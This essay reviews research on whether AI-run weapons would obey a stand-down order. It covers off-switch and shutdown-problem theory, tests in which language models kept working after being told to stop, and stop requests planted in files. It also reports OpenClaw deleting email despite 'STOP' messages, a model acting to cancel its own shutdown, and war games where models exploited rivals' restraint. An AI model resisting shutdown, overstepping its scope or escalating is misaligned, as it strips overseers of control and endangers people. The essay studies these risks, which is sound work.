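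In an illustrative case, a robot estimates that an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting regardless is worth 8.5 on average (9.5 − 1). Deferring to an operator who stops the action only when it is bad is worth 9.5, because this avoids the loss and keeps the gain.

Now suppose that false stop orders block a share *q* of the good actions. Deferring is then worth 9.5(1 − *q*), which falls below 8.5 once *q* passes about 10.5%. If the operator also lets half of the bad actions through, the limit drops to about 5.3%. It also depends heavily on how sure the robot is:

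| Robot's estimate that the action is bad | Value of acting regardless | Value of deferring to a faultless operator | Share of false stops at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief about an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring is

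Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

*π*′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring when it is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

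Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants does less for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty within a badly chosen goal doesn't lead a machine to accept that the goal is wrong. A robot told to maximise human satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

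Still, the game fits one part of a stand-down well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that perfectly understands its owner's wishes may lack some key fact that the owner has. A peace agreed an hour ago is one such fact. A boat's radar would not reveal it, but a boat that treated a stop order as information about the world would have good reason to obey.

### When an enemy can press the button too

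In the off-switch game, only the robot's own operator can press the switch. In war, the enemy would also want to press it, to stop the attacks that most help the boat's owner. If the enemy alone controlled the switch in the worked example, he would stop every action that was good for the owner and allow every bad one, and deferring would be worth −1. Under the general formula, deferring can benefit the owner only if, on average, whoever holds the switch is less likely to press it as the action becomes more valuable to the owner. An enemy would be more likely to press it.

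The robot's choice depends on the share of stop orders it expects to be false, which may differ from the true share. A navy that trains its boats against constant spoofing teaches them to expect many false stop orders. In a real ceasefire, the boats would apply that expectation to the genuine order.

The operator may also be out of contact, with probability *c*. If the boat must wait when it hears nothing, deferring is worth 9.5(1 − *c*), so acting without asking is better when jamming succeeds more than about 10.5% of the time. If the boat may go ahead when it hears nothing, deferring is worth 9.5 − *c*, which is never less than the 8.5 from acting without asking. But under this second rule, a jammer left running after a ceasefire would keep the boat fighting.

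The game also ignores the time spent waiting for an answer. In the example, a faultless operator adds only one point, so acting immediately is better if the delay loses more than that, as it probably would against an incoming missile.

The hardest case is an order that may be real or fake. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that the government orders a stand-down and a 4% chance that the enemy sends an identical false order. An order that arrives is then genuine one time in five. If an attack in wartime is worth 8.5, as before, obeying is better only if the software counts an attack during a ceasefire as a loss of more than 34 (0.8 × 8.5 ÷ 0.2).

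If the designers set that loss at 340, the boats would stop for any order with more than about a 2.4% chance of being genuine. That would help keep the peace, but during a war the enemy could halt the fleet with crude forgeries. Setting the loss at 10 would protect the fleet from forgeries but make it ignore a real order that it couldn't authenticate. Authentication can reduce both kinds of error by making real orders easier to tell from forgeries.

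### Preferences that don't compare long runs with short ones

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which features of an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. In the paper's basic setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Thornley proved that under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. Most of the conditions seem mild. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and choose a higher chance of a better result over a lower chance. It must also be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.

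This would be harmless if useful agents had no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that they usually will. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, and in that case it will prefer that nobody presses the button.

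Thornley showed that an agent willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is a problem for a navy, which wants patient planning software because a plan that covers only one move is rarely much use.

Any agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes dropping completeness. A person may be unable to choose between a career in law and one in music, even after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. That person isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the extra money. Thornley calls this incomparability a preferential gap. He would train agents to have such gaps between all runs of different lengths, while still preferring good runs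 to bad ones of the same length.

He adds a rule called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent should never accept a worse result for a given shutdown time just to make another shutdown time more likely. Suppose a boat loses one point if it hides from radio contact. It then has 11 points instead of 12 if its run ends at hour 12, and 47 instead of 48 if its run ends at hour 48. Hiding makes the longer run more likely, but it is worse at each length, so the boat stays in contact.

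One objection is that incomplete preferences may not stay incomplete. The online essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that blocks the button in some situations and presses it in others, keeping the overall chance of a press the same. A fleet that did this might trigger its own recall on ten quiet days and block it on the ten days when it had good targets. The admirals would get the number of recalls they intended but would no longer choose the days. Thornley replied in the comments that this process can only fill gaps in an agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones, and that his rule already makes the agent prefer not to resist.

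His reply assumes that resistance always has some downside for the agent, which may not be true in war. A boat that switches off its radio becomes harder for the enemy to find, so silence could raise its score for every possible length of run. Timestep Dominance then wouldn't rule out silence, and the boat could miss the order to stand down without giving anything up to avoid it.

Thorstad also thinks the theorem about tampering leaves out the effect of the request itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked, and an AI might likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. He adds that a request is evidence that something is wrong. Both points are reasonable for an agent that cares about its owner's wishes and receives requests only from its owner, but a military AI could also receive requests from an enemy.

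His other criticism is that neutrality about run length lowers performance. In the simple grid worlds where Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on Thornley's proposal, an agent could sometimes collect more coins by extending its run. An agent trained to be neutral about length extends its run only about half the time, however many coins it misses. If the short run yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, it would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent could get 100.

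Being neutral about how long a run lasts could be a serious drawback in a weapon. If a boat's software has this neutrality and treats being sunk as just another way for a run to end, the boat has no reason to spend fuel dodging a torpedo. Its designers would have to train it to resist being sunk by the enemy while still accepting shutdown by its owner.

The paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. Its robot tries to satisfy human preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that preferences about the task shouldn't depend on preferences about shutdown, or vice versa. This separation is hard to maintain in a ceasefire, because whether sinking a frigate counts as a success depends on whether the order to stop has been given.

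### A machine whose main goal is to switch off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the AI pursues because it can't reach the off switch. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson explored a similar idea earlier.

Conitzer proposes placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments) with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers should also let the AI escape it and reach the button. For example, if they fear the AI could gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that triggers shutdown on a single visit and tell the AI about it.

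Conitzer argues informally that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI by this route if four assumptions hold. First, every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to reach the shutdown button. Second, developers test an AI between those two levels before building a stronger one. Third, that AI presses the button immediately. Fourth, the developers then stop building stronger AI. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and lists ways they could fail. An AI might delay its shutdown to finish other work, create further AIs to make sure it stays off, or sway the people it talks to without leaving the inner sandbox. Developers might respond to a shutdown by making the button harder to reach.

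This safety valve responds to an AI's abilities, whereas a stand-down has to respond to a political decision. A navy could perhaps adapt the idea by sending the boats a code for their own shutdown button when peace came. A boat whose main goal was to switch off would use the code immediately, but it would use a code from the enemy just as quickly, and might help the enemy find one. Conitzer also worries about people coming to depend on an AI that one day works out how to reach its button, which for a fleet could happen in the middle of a battle.

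### Several commanders and many machines

These models mostly involve one human and one machine, but a military system answers to several people and works with other systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer, an operator and a user may all have claims on the same agent, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It describes designing an agent that is reliably corrigible and still keeps ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem.

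A ceasefire could make this conflict severe. Suppose a president orders a fleet home and an admiral who opposes the peace orders it to continue. Both may hold valid codes. A fixed ranking that puts the president first would settle this case, but it would need more rules for a coup or for a coalition in which two governments share boats. Lawyers and politicians would have to agree on these rules before engineers could build them in.

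With more than one machine, deference also depends on what each expects the other to do. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extended the off-switch game to two robots, each of which can act or ask a human to choose for it. They call the system corrigible only if both robots asking is the only stable outcome. When the robots share the same payoffs and are unsure which of two jobs the human wants done, both ask across some range of beliefs and human reliability. When they are unsure whether their interests conflict, the pattern is harder to predict, and in some cases one robot becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. Testing one boat may therefore reveal little about how two would behave together.

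Dable-Heath and colleagues also considered a defender that can ask for help while facing an adversary, as in cybersecurity. Here too, whether the defender defers depends on its beliefs about the game and the human's rationality. This version is closer to war, but the adversary is an opponent in the game and doesn't forge the human's orders.

An AI that accepts shutdown may still delegate to agents that can't be shut down, like the drones without receivers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes modifying an agent's goal so that every agent it creates also accepts correction, as do any agents those create in turn. The modified goal penalises creating agents that lack this property. It also lets the agent reject updates to its subordinates as well as to itself, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. According to the paper, performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody requests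 an update.

The paper doesn't fully define what counts as creating an agent. As a short-term approximation, it suggests counting actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. That would cover a planning system that trains its own successor, but not a boat that passes coordinates to a missile battery, lays a mine or persuades a human officer to attack at dawn. Most of what a machine causes in a war would fall outside the approximation.

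### Switching off in the middle of a task

Even a perfectly obedient machine needs a definition of stopping. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that is constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If the agent lets go of its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They also warn that requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping could have unintended results.

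The same choice is more dangerous with a minelaying boat. If it cuts its engines halfway through a job, it leaves a partial minefield and drifts, perhaps with the only accurate record of where the mines are. If the order means "make the area safe", the boat has to keep working, possibly for days, with its sensors, its engines and some freedom to plan. In that time, it could do most of what its owner wanted to prevent by stopping it. An aircraft can't switch off in flight without falling.

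A stand-down is therefore more like a change of goal than a loss of power. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes shutdown as a switch between two goals, one for when the button is unpressed and another for when it is pressed. The second goal presumably includes shutting down the agent's tools and subordinates, and it can go wrong just as the first can. For example, software whose stand-down goal is to make the sea safe might reasonably conclude that an approaching enemy minesweeper threatens that work.

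Soares and colleagues also note that an agent can't be told to put preserving its ability to shut down above everything else, because it might spend large resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. Before a crisis began, designers would need to decide how much speed and range a weapon should give up to keep its subordinates recallable, and how long it may stay active to clean up. The answers would differ for a minelayer, a swarm of drones and a planning agent.

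## Tests and incidents in which AI systems were told to stop

Since 2025, several research groups have given AI systems a task, told them partway through to stop, and counted how often they carried on. The systems were language models solving maths problems, repairing software or steering a robot dog. None was a weapon, so the results don't show how often a fleet of boats would fail to stop. But they do test the mechanism that worried the theorists, in which a system puts finishing its task ahead of an order to stop. Other researchers have tried to remove that mechanism by training small agents to have no preference about when they shut down.

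### Palisade's maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen language models worked through maths problems, running a command after each one to get the next. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 trials.

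OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when nobody had asked them to allow it. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. When the researchers added a request to comply with shutdown to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even at the expense of its current task lowered the rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

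*Existential Indifference* gives a higher maximum, 97%, for models explicitly instructed not to interfere. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. According to BlueDot, a training organisation that hosted a small rerun of the test, Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt (standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages) than when it was in the user's message. This is a concern for a navy, which would probably put its recall rules in standing instructions and the mission in the day's orders.

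Thorstad thinks the results support only modest conclusions. They come from a single task in which carrying on did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the first request came from Grok 4. The results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair point about AI in general, but a navy would buy a particular model, and these three models had behaved almost alike until the researchers asked them to allow shutdown. A model might stop more readily if carrying on would kill people, but a military mission would also come with more forceful orders to finish it.

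### Whether the instructions were unclear

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, interpretability researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed that ambiguous instructions explained the result. The user had asked the model to answer all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting its answers, without saying which request took priority. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions step by step, running each version 1,000 times.

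| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Also comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

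Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model passed only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that looked around briefly and then complied would have failed, so the 7% in the top row doesn't mean that Gemini defeated the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions, over 500 runs. Palisade had tried its own clearer wording, but some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than theirs. Their wording had also explained that complying meant continuing to ask for problems.

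The BlueDot rerun was a one-week project on o4-mini with 100 runs per condition. When the system prompt said to "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task", the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted under instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, but zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

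Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test is better evidence about accidents from unclear instructions than about models with an agenda of their own. A commenter on their post disagreed, arguing that the models had worked out that a shutdown would block their task, and that they complied in the clarified version only because current models give explicit instructions even more weight. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a future model might find. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about a single task without having any general tendency to preserve itself.

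For a stand-down it doesn't much matter who is right, because the boats that scored points for an empty strait had no general survival drive either. The explanation that the instructions were unclear is quite close to the military problem. An order to hold the strait conflicts with an order to accept recall as soon as the recall arrives, and the software needs a rule for which to follow. A navy can write that rule in advance, and these tests suggest that doing so helps a great deal. But someone has to foresee the conflict, and a rule that puts stop orders above all others also makes a forged stop order more powerful.

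In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, it raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. It failed far less often after an advance warning, but it raised that possibility in 89% of those failures. Armed forces regularly send mock orders in exercises, so a weapon's software might treat a real recall as another test. Onoda made a similar mistake when he dismissed genuine leaflets about the end of the war as a trick.

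### A robot on patrol

Palisade Research later moved the experiment to a physical machine. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog. It could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. The room contained a large red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and the model sometimes saw a person press it.

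The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 trials in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results are weak evidence that the model behaves differently in the two settings. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it.

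Patrolling is closer to a military task than arithmetic is, and the result at least shows that this behaviour isn't limited to models that only handle text. However, the result depended partly on the button's design. A press took effect only at the robot's next action, so the model could detect the coming shutdown and still respond. A switch that cut the power immediately would have removed that opportunity, but it would be no use for an aircraft in flight.

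### Stop orders that a model can check

The models Palisade tested could not reliably find out who had sent the shutdown message. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer models a way to check. The team, which includes Thornley, took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model under test to respond. The instructions identified a trusted operator by a cryptographic key. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the request's signature to be checked before deciding.

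The requests came in six versions, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled. The team inserted each version at ten points in 50 tasks from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are standard sets of programming tasks. SWE-chat contains sessions that real developers recorded while working with an AI assistant.

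Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most of the failures came from Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Each of the other four models failed in at most 1.1% of tests on SWE-bench and on Terminal-Bench, and in none on SWE-chat.

These rates are far below Palisade's, but the two tests measured different things. Palisade counted models that kept working past a shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to a request and blocked any task commands it issued. A model's agreement to stop doesn't prove that the process would have ended, so the lower rates can't show that models became more obedient between 2025 and 2026.

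Even a very low failure rate can matter in a fleet. If each of 100 boats had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring the recall, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would keep fighting (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). But boats running copies of the same software wouldn't fail independently. They might all obey, or a situation missing from their training might cause most of them to fail together.

### Genuine requests and planted ones

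Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same six requests without any trusted operator or signature, so that the model saw only plain text. They also hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its work, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. Stopping was then the wrong response, because anyone able to edit the file could have written the request. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
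|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The models had no way to check who sent a stop request, and those that stopped most readily for their operators were generally also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Gemini rarely ignored a real request but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request, but also nearly half of the real ones. The boat in the earlier example faces the same trade-off because it can't tell a genuine recall from the enemy's copy. Only DeepSeek did fairly well on both kinds of request, and 32 planted requests per model is a small sample.

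The signature check seems to have helped a great deal. Fable 5 ignored 23% of requests without it and none with it. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes, because the version with signatures also listed stopping as one of the model's options, included a reminder that the model could verify the request, and was tested at ten points in each recording instead of one. The attack tested was also crude, just a sentence planted in a file. Biyani and colleagues warn that models might accept subtler forgeries, and a navy would have to expect those from an enemy with a cyber command.

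Authentication also doesn't guarantee obedience. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures, or slightly under 1% of all tests, came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. In one case Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Of the four conditions, this case met those for receiving the order and recognising it as genuine, but not the one for obeying it.

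An operator might not notice a failure quickly. In 77% of the failing responses in the runs without signatures, the agent continued its task without registering a refusal or delay. Someone watching only for refusal messages would have missed these cases, so a navy would have to watch what its boats do as well as what they report.

### Why the models carried on

A separate AI model sorted the failing responses by the reasons they gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the collection, the model put the task ahead of the order. On SWE-bench, 14.4% mentioned that the work was nearly finished, but about half gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish what caused the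 behaviour.

In a few rare cases, a model treated the order to stop as a deadline. When told that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop at once, Kimi responded that it needed to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out. People have reacted to ceasefires in a similar way. On 11 November 1918, some Allied units kept attacking until the armistice took effect at 11 a.m., although their commanders knew it was coming.

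Evidence is mixed on whether resistance increases as a task nears completion. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, while on Terminal-Bench they peaked around the middle and then fell. SWE-chat showed no clear trend. The effect of wording also varied by setting, although the notice of cancellation produced the fewest failures in all three collections. That may be mildly encouraging for a stand-down, since a navy can tell its boats that the mission is over as well as telling them to stop. A plain order to stop had the highest failure rate on SWE-chat, where Qwen ignored 18.2% of such orders.

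A model that recognises a test could behave more obediently than it would in real use. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their average scores after the stop request were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the judges thought SWE-chat transcripts were about as likely to be tests as real ones were. Four of the models had no failures on SWE-chat, which is therefore more reassuring than the same result would be on the other two collections. However, the models under test may have noticed different clues from the judges.

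The experiment also begins when the request arrives, so it would not detect a boat that slipped out of radio range to avoid its recall. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop and still get a perfect score. There is some evidence that models act before they are asked to stop. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and took steps to get the plan cancelled. Every goal in the ShutdownMod tests also came from the model's instructions. A goal left over from training might produce more resistance, and the team suggests testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

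A military system might also have to shut down other machines. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting others. If a navy used an AI agent to recall its boats, an agent that behaved this way might not pass on the order, even if every boat would have obeyed it.

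### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

The models in these tests came from ordinary training. Thornley's proposal would change the training so that an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one but still does good work in either. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using very simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

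The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward for collecting coins is

0.9^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *n* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, *i* is the current run's position in the series, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent's first two runs were both long. In the third run, the best long route earns 0.9 and the best short route earns about 1.11, so the reward favors varying the length. The agent can't alternate because it has no memory of its earlier choices. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

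Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time, while the specially trained agents pressed it about half the time. Both groups collected nearly all the coins available for the length they chose, and the special training took about as many runs as ordinary training.

These agents faced the same grids in testing as in training. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks instead, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length of run. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

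The networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms. For a single choice between two lengths, 0.75 corresponds to picking one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%, so the training carried over to new grids, but not perfectly. A language model that chose among written descriptions of similar options scored 0.96. The networks were also 11% and 18% more useful on the new grids than networks with ordinary training. Usefulness here means collecting a large share of the coins available within the chosen length, so this result does not answer Thorstad's complaint that neutral agents miss whatever they could have gained from running longer.

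A neutral agent may still delay its own shutdown half the time, but Thornley and colleagues argue that in realistic settings, where an agent can only change the odds of being shut down, it will be unwilling to give anything up to change them. They compare an agent that did so to a person who decides by tossing a coin and then spends money to bias the coin. They call their arguments for this claim plausible but somewhat speculative. In later runs by the same group on two small language models, the training roughly halved the probability that a model would give something up to influence when it shut down.

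Halving the rate is useful, but it is far from a guarantee. The grids also contain no enemy, so they can't test the earlier case of a boat that gains from switching off its radio no matter how long its mission lasts.

### Agents that went wrong in use

An agent can do damage by acting outside its instructions, even if it never disobeys an order to stop. In Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the software engineer Chris Boyd said he had been using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to compile a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts.

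This was a failure of scope, and it matters for a stand-down mainly because switching off the agent wouldn't unsend the messages. A military planning agent with access to too many systems could likewise send instructions to units that its operators never meant it to reach. The operators would have to find and cancel all of those instructions before they could say that the agent had stood down.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw kept running after Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, told it to stop. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she says she had told it to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her email at speed. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her messages included "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", according to TechBriefly (2026), and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. It stopped only when she killed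 all the processes on the machine, she wrote in an exchange that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Her original instruction had disappeared before the deletions began. Language models can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw summarised the older parts of the conversation. TechBriefly reports that the summary left out the instruction to ask first. Any agent that works for days on a similar model could lose a rule in the same way, including a rule about when to stand down. Engineers could reduce this danger by storing such rules outside the conversation and having separate software enforce them.

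It is less clear why the stop messages had no effect. The model may have disobeyed by reading them and carrying on, or the messages may have waited in a queue and not reached it while it was deleting. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instructions and wouldn't do so again, but a language model can produce such an apology in either case. Military investigators would need better records, such as when each order reached the model and what it did next.

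This was one incident with an experimental hobbyist tool, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore their owners. Yue could stop the agent because she could get to the machine, which the crew of a command ship can't do with a boat 200 miles away.

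## How AI players behave in simulated crises

In the shutdown tests, the order to stop came from the system's own side. In a crisis, a system may also have to respond to a rival that has begun to retreat. War games in which language models play national leaders offer some evidence on whether an AI player backs down when its opponent does. An AI's response to a retreat matters even if it only gives advice, because a government whose advisers treat every enemy withdrawal as a chance to advance may never order a stand-down.

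### The games of 2020 and 2024

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on a war game in which people played governments with partly autonomous forces. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly of de-escalation. Because the players were human, this conclusion is expert judgement about future machines rather than a measurement of machine behaviour.

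In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same language model. Each nation chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 days. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues found that none of the five models they tested de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the course of a game.

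Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The design also couldn't isolate how the models responded to a retreat, because no nation followed a script to withdraw and stay withdrawn.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The study that comes closest to the question is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

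The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Eight were concessions, including one to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight in any game. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Models sometimes moved to a less violent action, which Payne counts as de-escalation. In 95% of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon.

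Players rarely faced a rival that had clearly backed down, and the few cases where they did are not encouraging. In one game, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, although its instructions warned of an imminent nuclear attack. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually raised the pressure until it won.

GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. In their written reasoning, its opponents often took this restraint as a sign that they could safely escalate. In a game with a deadline, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat "suggests their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

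The most peaceful game was between two copies of GPT-5.2. Neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though the game lasted 40 turns and one side slowly lost ground. One game isn't enough to tell whether each copy was responding to the other's restraint or would have held back against any opponent.

Threats usually didn't make the opponent de-escalate. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and attacks, and after 77 of the 285 explicit conditional threats (27%).

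### How much the rules explain

The scoring gave players a strong reason not to reciprocate de-escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. If a rival withdrew its forces, a player would gain territory by launching an offensive but nothing by withdrawing too.

A game could end with a decisive territorial lead, a surrender, an all-out nuclear attack by both sides, or the last turn, but not with a mutual withdrawal. If both players withdrew, the next turn began with the same reward for whoever attacked first. The game therefore did not meet Schelling's requirement that compliance end the danger, and a player that expected its rival to exploit a concession was often right.

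The instructions also encouraged players to stand firm. In one scenario they were warned that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. Many people would probably be reluctant to concede under these instructions, and Payne had no human players for comparison. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but they were older models.

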